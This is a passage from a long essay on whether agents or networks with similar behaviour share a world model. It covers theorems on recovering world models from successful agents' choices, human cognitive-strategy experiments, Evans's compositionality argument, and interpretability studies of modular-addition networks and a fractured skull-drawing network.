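The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's preferences among all possible actions satisfy certain axioms of consistency, such as preferring A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, then she acts as if she were maximising expected utility. Her preferences determine both the utilities and the probabilities. But Richens and colleagues observe that these probabilities describe only the agent's choices. A consistent driver who avoids a bridge because she thinks it is usually closed satisfies Savage's axioms even if the bridge has never closed. They add that we may be able to fit a utility function and a world model even to a policy that picks every action at random. Because the beliefs Savage's theorem recovers may be false, it can't show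 that two consistent agents have learned the same thing about their environment.

### Goals, failures and either-or questions

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is successful rather than consistent. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions to choose from, and the transition probabilities never change.

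A simple goal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. An agent can also receive a sequence of these sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is the sequence's *depth*, n. Sequences can be joined with "or" to give the agent a choice. For example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a fixed series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

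The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, regardless of how it was built or trained. It has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 80% of the time.

To see how success reveals a model, put a level crossing in the drivers' town. Each time a driver tries it, the barrier is up with some probability p, and he gets across. Now give him a choice of two tasks:

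- turn left now, and then get across on *at most* k of your next ten attempts; or
- turn right now, and then get across on *more than* k of them.

After the first turn, he can return to the crossing by any road, but he can't affect the barrier, so his first turn is a bet on how often it will be up.

Suppose p is 0.7. The chance of at most six successes in ten is 35%, so when k is 6 a perfect driver turns right. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so when k is 7 he turns left. An observer who raises k from 0 and watches only the first turn sees it change from right to left at 7, and estimates p as 7/10 without visiting the crossing.

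An imperfect driver with a δ of 0.5 may take the worse side of a bet whenever its chance of winning is at least half that of the better side. In this example, this condition holds only when k is 6 or 7, so he switches sides at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

For N attempts, let X be the number of successes and k* the value of k at which the choice switches. The failure rate ensures that P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For a perfect agent this is one half, which makes k* the median of X. For δ = 0.1 it is 0.474. A standard inequality, due to Chebyshev, then limits how far k* can be from the average, Np. Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for trying the crossing and one for the result, and the first turn adds another, so n = 2N + 1. Writing P for the true probability P(s′ | s, a) and P̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues obtain

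|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer can estimate the whole transition function by repeating the questions for every state, action and next state. This estimate is a world model in the predictive sense, and it comes from the agent's choices alone.

### Two successful agents in the same environment

Take a transition with P = 0.5, goals up to depth 101 (fifty attempts) and δ = 0.1. The bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. If a second agent meets the same standard in the same environment, its policy also yields an estimate within 0.075 of the truth, whatever the agent is made of. The two estimates therefore can't be far apart:

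|P̂₁ − P̂₂| ≤ |P̂₁ − P| + |P − P̂₂| ≤ about 0.15.

The agents needn't behave alike. One driver may return to the crossing by the high street and the other along the river, but their models are similar because both have to fit the same town. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, u was the chance that systems with unlike models would match on a test. If two agents both meet this standard, the chance that the models in their policies differ by more than 0.15 on such a transition is zero.

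That is a strong conclusion to draw from behaviour, but a difference of 0.15 still means that one policy could imply a chance of 0.43 and the other 0.57. To guarantee agreement within 0.01 at the same failure rate, the agents would need to handle goals of depth about 22,000, with more than 11,000 attempts at a single transition. The length of the goals matters more than skill. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, still meets the 0.075 bound at depth 901.

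The bound also depends on the transition's probability. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.015 at depth 101, so an agent can succeed while treating that event as impossible. For a turn that always leads to the same street, P(1 − P) is 0 and so is the error. In a town with no randomness, two agents that pass the test therefore have exactly the same transition function in their policies. The route driver isn't a counterexample, because her 9,900 memorised routes don't help with a goal like "turn left at the church three times, by any way you like" if none of them makes that turn.

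Richens and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random wandering, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and gave them goals with depths from 10 to 600.

| Training steps | Average error at depth 10 | Average error at depth 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
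| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still recovered a good model. The remaining error may come mostly from the agents' own estimates of the environment. In 10,000 steps an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

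The experiment shows that the recovery method can extract a model from an agent's choices alone when the agent has one. It is weaker evidence that success *requires* a model, because the agents were built to learn a transition function and plan with it. Agents trained without an explicit model would have been a harder test.

The theorem also requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action can act optimally even if its policy places no bounds on the transition probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action gives the best chance of reaching its target, but not how good that chance is. In the extreme case, where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices give no information about those effects. A thermostat can likewise switch the heating on at the right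 moments without its behaviour indicating how quickly the room will warm up.

### Success at a single goal

Most agents don't face thousands of contrived bets about level crossings. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask how much a policy reveals about its environment if it is optimal for only one reward, such as a payment for each minute spent at home.

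Harwood and colleagues begin with an observer who knows nothing about the environment and considers all possible transition functions equally likely. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that always take the same action in the same state. They show that each of these policies is optimal in an equal share of environments. If one policy is optimal in some environment, swapping the effects of its actions with those of a second policy wherever the two differ creates an environment in which the second is optimal, because it now has the effects the first had before. They also show that ties for the best policy almost never occur. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the original set, which provides n log₂ m bits of information.

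With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 95 trillion policies, and the best one carries about 46 bits of information. The environment has 1,900 unknowns, because each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 20 probabilities, one for each possible next state, and 19 of them are free since they must add up to 1. The policy therefore provides about one bit for every 41 unknowns. The 46-bit figure is the same for any reward that isn't constant, whether the agent adds up rewards over a fixed period, discounts later ones or maximises the long-run average.

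A driver who only ever goes home needs to know only which way to go at each junction. In almost any town, two perfect drivers with the same home will share exactly this knowledge. But one may believe that the left turn at the church gets him through nine times in ten, while the other believes it is only slightly better than going straight on. Both beliefs are consistent with their success at getting home.

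Harwood and colleagues measure only what an observer can learn from a policy, which may be less than the agent knows, and they make no claim about how the agent represents the information. Their proof also assumes exactly optimal policies. Even so, they show that success at one goal leaves nearly all of the environment undetermined, whereas Richens and colleagues show that success at a suitable family of goals determines every transition within a known error. The range of goals therefore matters at least as much as the scores when inferring from two systems' success that they share a model.

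### Agents that are good on average

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent without memory will do worse than that rate allows on some sufficiently deep goal. They propose certifying agents one transition at a time. A web agent, for example, may depend heavily on a few steps, such as logging in or submitting an order, and succeed with a completely wrong model of pages it never needs. Their bound applies only to transitions on which the agent passes the relevant tests, and the certifying procedure needs the true transition probability to check against. Two agents certified on the same transitions could therefore model those accurately but disagree about the rest of the environment.

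Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average over the diagnostic goals. His Theorem 1 also covers agents that choose at random, as many trained systems do. The proof rests on what a bad bet costs. If the better side of a bet has a chance of ½ + m and the agent picks the worse side with probability w, then its regret is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

When the chances are 75% and 25%, m is 0.25, so a regret of 0.1 means that the agent picks the wrong side 15% of the time. When the chances are nearly equal, wrong bets cost almost nothing and reveal almost nothing. To allow for this, Nayebi picks a margin γ between 0 and ½ and relies on the bets that are at least that far from even. For N attempts and an average regret δ̄, the average error of the recovered model is at most

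t/√N + δ̄/c + a term that shrinks like 1/N,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

Longer goals shrink the first and last terms but not δ̄/c, which always exceeds δ̄ because c is below 1. An agent with an average regret of 0.05 therefore has no guarantee of an average error below 0.05, however long its goals are. Two such agents may differ by 0.1 on average. A low average error can also include large mistakes about individual transitions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions to estimate. With an average error of 0.05, an agent could be completely wrong about 100 of them, and an equally successful agent could be completely wrong about a different 100.

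### Environments that the agent can't fully see

A person never sees the whole state of the world, and a language model receives only text. Richens and colleagues left the case of hidden states as an open problem, and several papers have since extended their result.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows the agent to choose randomly if δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could settle every either-or question by tossing a fair coin, so its choices would reveal nothing. He also shows that simpler questions are enough. A choice between at most k and more than k successes in ten attempts covers 1,024 possible sequences of results, whereas each of his questions needs only two sequences, r successes in a row and s failures in a row.

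Cifuentes finds that the theorem still holds when the agent can't see the state, which he admits is counterintuitive. In a town where every corner looks the same, a driver who wanders at random will eventually have tried the level crossing fifty times without ever knowing he was there. Only his first turn, the bet, requires any knowledge. Cifuentes traces the result to the way the goals are worded. They refer to the true state of the town, so a driver can bet well only if he knows the true probability. If the goals referred only to what he sees, a perfect driver in that town wouldn't need to know its layout. A penalty for taking too long might also undo the result, since the proof relies on random wandering being good enough.

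Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, look for a model of what the agent will observe. They assume that an experimenter can restart the environment and recreate a history, at least approximately. As with Moore's experiments, this can be done with a language model but not with a person.

Nayebi also phrases his bets in terms of future observations. He proves that even perfect answers to yes-or-no bets may not reveal what the agent expects to see. An agent that thinks an event has a 60% chance and one that thinks it has a 90% chance will both bet on it. To tell them apart, the experimenter can offer a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error in the estimated probabilities is at most 2δ̄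 + 1/(4K²). With no regret (δ̄ = 0), this bound allows a typical error of 0.5 for one lottery, which is too large to be useful, and 0.05 for ten.

His result about memory doesn't require recovering a model. Suppose two streets look identical, but the event the driver is betting on has a 75% chance in one and a 25% chance in the other. If the driver's memory is the same whichever way he got there, he has to bet the same way in both, and his average regret across the two is one third. A driver with lower average regret must have remembered something that distinguishes the two streets. Any two systems that do well on these bets therefore share at least that distinction, though they may store it differently.

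### What the policy contains and what the agent uses

None of these theorems shows that an agent consults a model when it acts. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but does not establish "its specific use". Two agents with the same policy yield the same model, even if one searches a street plan and the other, like Block's machine, only looks up stored answers.

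The table of stored answers can be small. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method needs 50 either-or questions for each of the 2,000 transitions when N is 50, so the table must hold 100,000 first actions. After its first action, the agent only has to keep returning to the right state and trying the right action. To do that, it needs one stored action for getting from each state towards each other state, which adds fewer than 400 entries. This table would fit easily on a phone, and it could have a failure rate of zero on every goal that the proof uses. Shieber's calculations about tables larger than the universe therefore don't rule it out.

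A second agent could answer every question exactly as this table does by storing one number for each transition, the value of k at which its choice should switch, and checking each question against that number. Changing one stored number from 35 to 10 would change 25 of its answers at once, as happens when the map driver crosses out the bridge, whereas changing one entry in the table changes only one answer. An observer who runs the recovery method on the table finds 2,000 accurate probabilities, but only by comparing the entries with each other, which the agent that uses the table never does.

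Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so an agent that can handle all of them must be calculating something. A table covering *every* such goal is therefore ruled out by its size, not by the theorem about goals, which would also be true of the table.

Richens and colleagues infer that the inner activity of any sufficiently capable agent must also encode a world model, because that activity determines its policy. This is right for the agent's activity across all its goals. While it pursues a single goal, however, its activity need only contain enough to choose the next action, and an observer has to combine its choices across many goals to obtain the model. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe would find the transition function in the agent's activity while it pursues one goal.

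Richens and colleagues describe a way to change the theorem so that it recovers the model an agent actually uses. We assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*, rather than that it succeeds in the real environment. We can then use the same questions to recover that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is what we wanted to establish. And because it no longer assumes real success, two agents that meet the new condition could have completely different models.

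The method can also miss knowledge. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have an accurate model but plan badly. A driver who knows every street may still panic and do badly when he receives a long list of instructions. Failure at these goals is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks a model, for the same reason that a wrong answer about Sam's transparent popcorn bag was weak evidence.

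### Distinctions that no goal tests

Even perfect success at every goal doesn't fully determine an agent's world model. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. For example, if no delivery depends on the colour of a front door, one driver may remember every door's colour and another none.

The transition function also doesn't capture some less trivial differences. Suppose a state records the amount of traffic on the bridge and the length of the queue at the crossing. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can plan perfectly with the transition function and still not know which one causes the other at a given moment. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt found that agents need this kind of causal knowledge when they have to adapt to changes in the environment. Tests that vary the goals but never the town can't reveal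 whether two agents agree about these causes.

Nayebi identifies a similar gap for counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the bridge and the ring road are each clear on half of all mornings. One driver thinks they are always clear on the same mornings, and another thinks that whenever one is clear the other is jammed. If neither can check the roads before choosing, both give each road an even chance of being clear, and they plan identically. But if both get stuck on the bridge, the first driver will think the ring road would have been no better, while the second will think it would have been clear. Testing the drivers on goals that depend only on where their actions lead would not reveal that their models of the town differ, because they have the same transition function.

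## Different computations that yield the same competence

The route driver and Block's machine are invented examples, but people and artificial networks also sometimes reach the same results by different computations. These real cases weaken the inference from behaviour to a shared world model only if the two systems differ in their model of the subject, and not just in how they use it.

### Counting a minute and turning a shape

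As a graduate student at Princeton, the physicist Richard Feynman wanted to know what sets the pace when people count seconds in their heads. *It's as Simple as One, Two, Three* (Feynman, 1988) describes how he counted to 60 without looking at a clock. It took him 48 seconds the first time and between 47 and 49 on later tries. Running up and down the stairs or reading a newspaper didn't change his pace, and he could do almost anything while he counted except talk.

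At breakfast, Feynman reported that he could read while counting but couldn't talk. John Tukey, a fellow student who became a leading statistician, didn't believe the first claim and didn't see why the second should be true. Feynman read from a book, stopped at 48 seconds and told the others what he had read. Tukey then talked about Mary and her little lamb while counting and stopped at exactly his usual time. Feynman counted by saying the numbers to himself, while Tukey pictured a tape with numbers on it going by.

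Timing alone would not have revealed this. Feynman concluded that we can learn how people count without asking them, by observing what else they can do at the same time. Such tests are easy to misread, though. When Feynman typed while counting, he finished late because he paused at difficult words without noticing, but at first he seemed to be counting more slowly.

The tests revealed which resource each man used, inner speech or inner vision, but no difference in what the two represented about numbers. Both went through the same numbers in the same order at a steady rate, so in the structural sense they shared a model of the number sequence. Feynman later managed to read aloud while counting on his fingers, a third way of running through the same sequence. To find a difference in their models, we would need another kind of test, such as asking each man which number comes three before 41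 and seeing whether one could answer at once while the other had to count up to it.

Psychologists have studied a similar difference in mental rotation. People see two drawings and decide whether they show the same object from different angles or an object and its mirror image. Most take longer the further apart the angles are, as if they were turning one of the objects in their minds. One might therefore expect people with aphantasia, who can't form visual images at will, to fail the task.

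A man known as MX suddenly lost the ability to picture his wife's face. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* compares his results with those of ten people of similar age and occupation on a task that involved comparing objects, one of which had been turned. He was as accurate as they were. Their response times rose with the angle of the turn, apart from a drop at 180°, while his rose between 0° and 40°, stayed almost flat until 160° and, if anything, rose again at 180°. He said that he compared the angles between the objects by eye, a method that was slower overall but whose speed depended little on how far the object had been turned.

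MX was a single patient, but group studies have found similar results. According to *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, people with aphantasia have been as accurate as comparison groups at mental rotation, or more accurate, though several studies found them slower. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes an experiment by Liu and Bartolomeo that relied on memory instead of drawings. People with no imagery, typical imagery or vivid imagery answered questions such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Those without imagery were as accurate as the others, but slower on everything except spatial layouts.

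Response times can therefore reveal a difference that accuracy doesn't, as *Imagine, and you will find* also points out. But they don't always. In an eye-movement experiment in *Uncovering the cognitive processes underlying mental rotation*, participants used different rotation strategies as instructed, and neither speed (p = 0.77) nor accuracy (p = 0.90) differed significantly between strategies. This doesn't prove that the strategies take equally long, but it makes similar times weak evidence of a similar procedure.

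It is also unclear how much people with aphantasia differ from others in how they represent things. Liu and Bartolomeo suggest that they may form images good enough for the task but have no conscious access to them. If so, the groups may differ more in awareness than in representation. Even if people with aphantasia store facts where others store pictures, both groups may represent the same order of animals by length, in which case they would share a model of the animals' lengths in different formats.

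### Pictures, descriptions and a proof of mimicry

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether the mind stores what we visualise in a picture-like form or as propositions, which are abstract statements about what is where. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour alone could never settle this. An experiment always tests a representation together with a process that uses it, and a change in the process can make up for a change in the representation.

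His proof describes any such theory with three operations. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus into an inner representation I. Transformation, T, turns one representation into another. Decoding, D, turns a representation into a response. Now take a rival theory with different representations, and suppose that a one-to-one mapping f translates each representation in the original theory into its counterpart in the rival. Suppose also that a computer could calculate the reverse translation, f⁻¹. We can then give the rival these processes:

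T* = f T f⁻¹ and D* = D f⁻¹,

reading each from right to left. The rival translates back, does what the original does and, if it isn't yet time to respond, translates again. If T turns I₁ into I₂, then

T*(f(I₁)) = f(T(f⁻¹(f(I₁)))) = f(T(I₁)) = f(I₂).

The rival therefore passes through a matching series of states and gives the same response. If each of its steps takes as long as the corresponding step in the original, the response times match too.

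Anderson's example is an experiment by Cooper and Shepard in which people judge whether a tilted letter, such as R, is normal or mirror-reversed. In a picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. In a propositional theory, the mind stores a list of line segments, with their lengths, their angles from an axis and where they join, and it can change the angles in equally small steps. Both theories predict slower answers for letters that are further from upright.

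Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem didn't support Anderson's conclusions. He alleged several fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of competing theories. He argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. This exposes a real limit on the proof, because if mental pictures blur details that a list would keep, several lists correspond to one picture and no one-to-one mapping exists. Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional theory deserves equal credit just because it can accommodate results that favour images. Anderson had already answered that credit for a prediction belongs to a representation and a process together, and that researchers often only "intuit" that the representation implies the result.

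Pylyshyn objected to letting theorists adjust the process freely. A real program runs on a fixed set of basic operations, and its running time depends on them. If a theorist can set the speed of every step to fit the data, the theory no longer explains the data. He wanted independent evidence about the basic operations. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he thought the main way to choose between programs that behave alike was "relative complexity evidence", which concerns how much harder one task is than another. In the letter example, a list of angles doesn't explain why the mind should change them in small steps instead of all at once. Anderson replies that picture theorists have to assume small steps too.

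Anderson thought that considerations other than behaviour might narrow the choice. Observing a grid or a list in operation inside the brain would settle the question, but he saw no prospect of such direct evidence. He also considered efficiency, drawing a comparison with the programming language INTERLISP, which had lists for symbols, arrays for spatial data and strings for sequences. Lists could do all three jobs, but much more slowly. He found it plausible that the mind has separate codes for similar reasons, although a single code would make for a simpler theory.

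The proof is a weaker objection to a shared world model than it seems. The mapping f pairs every state of one system with a state of the other and preserves every transition between states. Two such systems have the same structure in different formats, like a drawn street plan and an equivalent list. Anderson himself agreed with the feeling that the distinction between two such theories becomes "almost meaningless".

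But f pairs whole representations, not their parts. Suppose damage alters one entry in each system. A wrong square in the grid puts a speck in the letter, while a wrong length in the list changes a whole stroke. The two systems match perfectly when undamaged, but similar damage affects them differently because they divide the letter up differently.

### A language of a hundred sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans described a case in which this division matters much more. A tiny language has ten names and ten predicates, such as "Ann" and "is tall", which combine to make 100 sentences, each a name followed by a predicate. One speaker, whom we can call the lister, has learned what each sentence means as a separate fact. Another, the composer, knows 20 word meanings and the rule that a sentence is true if the thing named has the property the predicate stands for. Both understand all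 100 sentences perfectly, so asking them what a sentence means won't distinguish them.

Evans argued that there is still a fact about which speaker is which, because their knowledge would grow and shrink differently. Suppose a learner is taught only the ten sentences about Ann and the ten that say someone is tall. These 19 sentences ("Ann is tall" belongs to both groups) contain every word in the language. A composer who has worked out the word meanings will understand the other 81 sentences, but a lister won't understand any of them. If the language gains an eleventh name, the composer has to learn one new word, while the lister has to learn ten new sentences.

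Loss works in a similar way. If the lister loses one stored fact through injury, she still understands 99 sentences. If the composer loses the meaning of one word, she loses the ten sentences that contain it and still understands 90. Losing a name and a predicate would leave her with 81.

The philosopher Martin Davies developed Evans's proposal into a requirement about causes. On his account, a speaker has separate knowledge of what "Ann" means if a single inner state helps to explain her understanding of all ten sentences about Ann. The causes inside the speaker then have the same structure as the derivations in the theory, where one statement about "Ann" contributes to ten conclusions.

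The requirement is needed because patterns of loss can mislead. A lister might store all ten of her facts about Ann in the same part of her brain, and one injury could then destroy them all, making her look like a composer. But if she discovered that "Ann" names a different woman from the one she thought, she would have to correct ten entries, while a composer would correct one. For Davies, learning, loss and revision are all evidence about the underlying causes, but no single pattern proves what those causes are.

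This difference remains despite Anderson's proof. If each word is either known or unknown, a composer can understand about a million different selections of the 100 sentences. A lister can understand any selection, which allows more than 10³⁰, so her possible states of knowledge can't be matched one-to-one with the composer's. We could link the lister's entries so that whatever happens to one entry about Ann happens to all ten, and she would then mimic the composer after any lesson or injury. But all ten would then have a single cause, which is what Davies requires of a composer.

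In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott asks when two language models have the same circuit, a group of connected components that does a particular job. His criteria include whether removing the circuit has similar effects in both models and whether it appears at a similar point in training, which closely resemble Evans's patterns of loss and learning. Trott also considers the circuit's layer, its links to other components and its place among the model's weights (the adjustable strengths of the connections).

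### Adding on a circle

Researchers can directly examine the procedures that networks learn for modular addition. This kind of addition starts again from zero after a fixed number, as on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 58 in this way. The networks always gave the right answer, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used at least two different procedures.

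Networks of both kinds place the numbers around a circle. In the clock procedure, the network adds the two numbers' angles. For example, ten o'clock is at 300° and three o'clock is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, or one o'clock. To add the angles, the network must multiply parts of one input by parts of the other.

In the pizza procedure, the network instead finds the point midway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint of ten and three lies a short way from the centre in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, or one o'clock again. The procedure fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. One and seven have the same midpoint as two and eight, the centre, although the sums are eight and ten. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still cause problems. The networks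 compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

They told the procedures apart by the score that a network gives each candidate answer c before it chooses the highest. For inputs a and b, the two procedures predict

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

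pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. For the correct answer, the last factor is 1 in both cases. The clock score is then the same for every pair, while the pizza score falls as the two numbers approach opposite sides. On a scale where a low value means that the score depends heavily on the distance between the inputs, one network scored 0.17 and another 0.85. The networks' answers were identical, but their degrees of confidence were not.

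A design choice determined which procedure the networks learned. A standard transformer learns how much attention to give each input, which lets it multiply inputs together. When Zhong and colleagues held the attention constant, the networks tended to learn the pizza procedure. As they gradually let it vary again, the networks switched fairly sharply to the clock procedure.

Later work disputes how different the procedures are. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat both as versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both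 lists. On this account, each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and combining the circles picks out the right one.

Different computations can look the same if they are described vaguely enough, since any two correct adders both add. But the description here is specific enough that it could be proved wrong. It predicts that the number of different circles grows only logarithmically with the range of numbers, and McCracken and colleagues found this growth in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks.

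Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that true clocks don't arise in ordinary training. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples and examined groups of neurons in the first layer after the attention step. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc of midpoints expected of a pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were again nearly indistinguishable on the researchers' measure.

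A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side, did differ. Its neurons needed four dimensions and kept the two numbers separate, so they preserved the order of the numbers, which a midpoint loses. Addition doesn't depend on the order, so this network makes an internal distinction the task doesn't require, like the lamp machine that tells two presses from four. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a projection of the larger shape, so the designs still share a structure.

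The dispute isn't over. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses the distance measure of Zhong and colleagues, and its networks, which add numbers up to 30, score between 0.976 and 0.990, far into the clock range. It also shows that a good fit can easily mislead, since clock-type and pizza-type formulas each explain 81% of the variation in artificial data of the other type.

This dispute doesn't affect whether the networks share a model, because they use the same circle on either view. Zhong and colleagues think the networks apply different procedures to it, like the two drivers who search one plan in opposite directions, while their critics think even the procedures are much the same. The networks that received less attention are better candidates for having different models. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by a strict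 criterion. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of these for later.

### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every possible input but are organised very differently inside. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture of its complete behaviour. Drawing the same kind of picture for each neuron shows how the network builds up the final image.

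One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor chose favourites from 15 pictures, and a program mutated the networks that drew them to make the next 15. Over many generations, this produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it in standard layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to copy the skull. They used gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts all the weights little by little to reduce the error, and the resulting skull looks identical to the original.

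In the bred network, the left and right halves of the picture match from the early layers on, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network shows no such symmetry until its last layer, and the neurons in its earlier layers show a patchwork of patterns that look nothing like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing one weight made the mouth taller or shorter and changing another made the skull wink, but the picture was still of a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and nearly always broke its symmetry. The researchers chose which examples to print, but they published the full set. To check that the disorder wasn't just a result of looking at neurons one by one, they also changed many weights together in random directions. The bred skull still varied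 in a meaningful way, but the trained one didn't.

They call the trained network's organisation fractured because it has separate mechanisms for things that should share one, such as the two sides of a face, and entangled because mechanisms that should be separate interfere with each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the two networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention, much like Kanai and Ma's two-variable system and its table.

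These two networks differ in the same way as the composer and the lister, but they produce a picture instead of a language. Both capture the colour of every pixel, but only the bred network uses the same machinery for both halves of the skull, so only its internal structure reflects the skull's symmetry. If sharing a model means preserving the same relations, the two networks share less than we might expect from their identical pictures.

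Kumar and colleagues argue that a network learns by moving to nearby settings of its weights, so learning a new face should be hard if those settings produce broken skulls. That is plausible, but the experiment only changed weights and didn't test learning. Gradient descent can also produce well-organised networks, though *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that it does so within a narrow range of depths and patterns of connection. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models chose the pictures. The rerun produced a cruder skull, and its network was much less fractured than the trained one but had no neat controls for the eyes or mouth.

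Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are fractured too. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, to add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it correctly answered nine in all three trials. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten each time. They infer that it used different procedures for stationery and for birds. The outputs alone don't establish this, because a single adding procedure would have made the same mistake if an earlier step had given it a wrong number. And according to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that a later model, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, uses the same mechanism to do ordinary sums, to find the month six months after August and to find the day five days after Wednesday.

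The same issue arises with street plans. A third driver might know the town from an atlas with two overlapping sheets, both of which include the bridge. The atlas records the same streets and connections as the map driver's single plan. When the bridge closes, the atlas driver crosses it out only on the sheet he has open, and for weeks he still plans trips over it whenever he uses the other sheet. If he forgets one sheet, he can still find the bridge on the other, whereas the map driver has no second record of it if he forgets his plan.

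Two drivers who search the same plan in opposite directions don't have this problem, since each has to cross out the bridge only once. A difference in procedure is therefore no evidence against a shared model. A difference in how two systems divide up their subject may be evidence against one, because it determines how much each has to relearn when something changes and how much each loses when something goes wrong. The atlas and the single plan contain the same model if we ask only whether both drivers know where the bridge leads today, but not if we expect drivers with the same model to respond alike to the news that the bridge has closed.

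## Whether successful systems become alike inside

There are many ways to count to 60 or draw one skull, partly because neither task demands much. Someone who infers a shared world model from similar behaviour can reply that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so systems that succeed at them tend to work alike. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins named this the contravariance principle, because the range of solutions shrinks as the difficulty grows. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) has since formalised it as theorems.

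Suppose the drivers must cope with any pattern of street closures. The route driver fails, because she can't store a route for every pattern. If they must also arrive promptly, the driver who explores until he finds the address fails too, and so does the atlas driver, who corrects only one of his two sheets. The map driver still succeeds, and so does his colleague who searches the same plan backwards.

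An extra requirement can only remove solutions, so that part of the principle is true by definition, but the remaining solutions need not resemble each other. An atlas driver who always corrected both sheets would pass all these tests, though his memory would divide up the town differently from the map driver's. The theorems need further assumptions to rule him out.

### Agents that remember only what they need

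Nayebi's Theorem 1 compares an agent's policy with its environment, while his Corollary 5 compares two agents. Both agents face the same bets on future observations, and each can use only its memory of the past. We choose a margin γ, say 0.25. After a given history, the clear answer to a bet is "yes" if the event's probability is at least 0.75 and "no" if it is at most 0.25. Between those values, the bet has no clear answer. The list of answers to all the bets is the history's decision profile.

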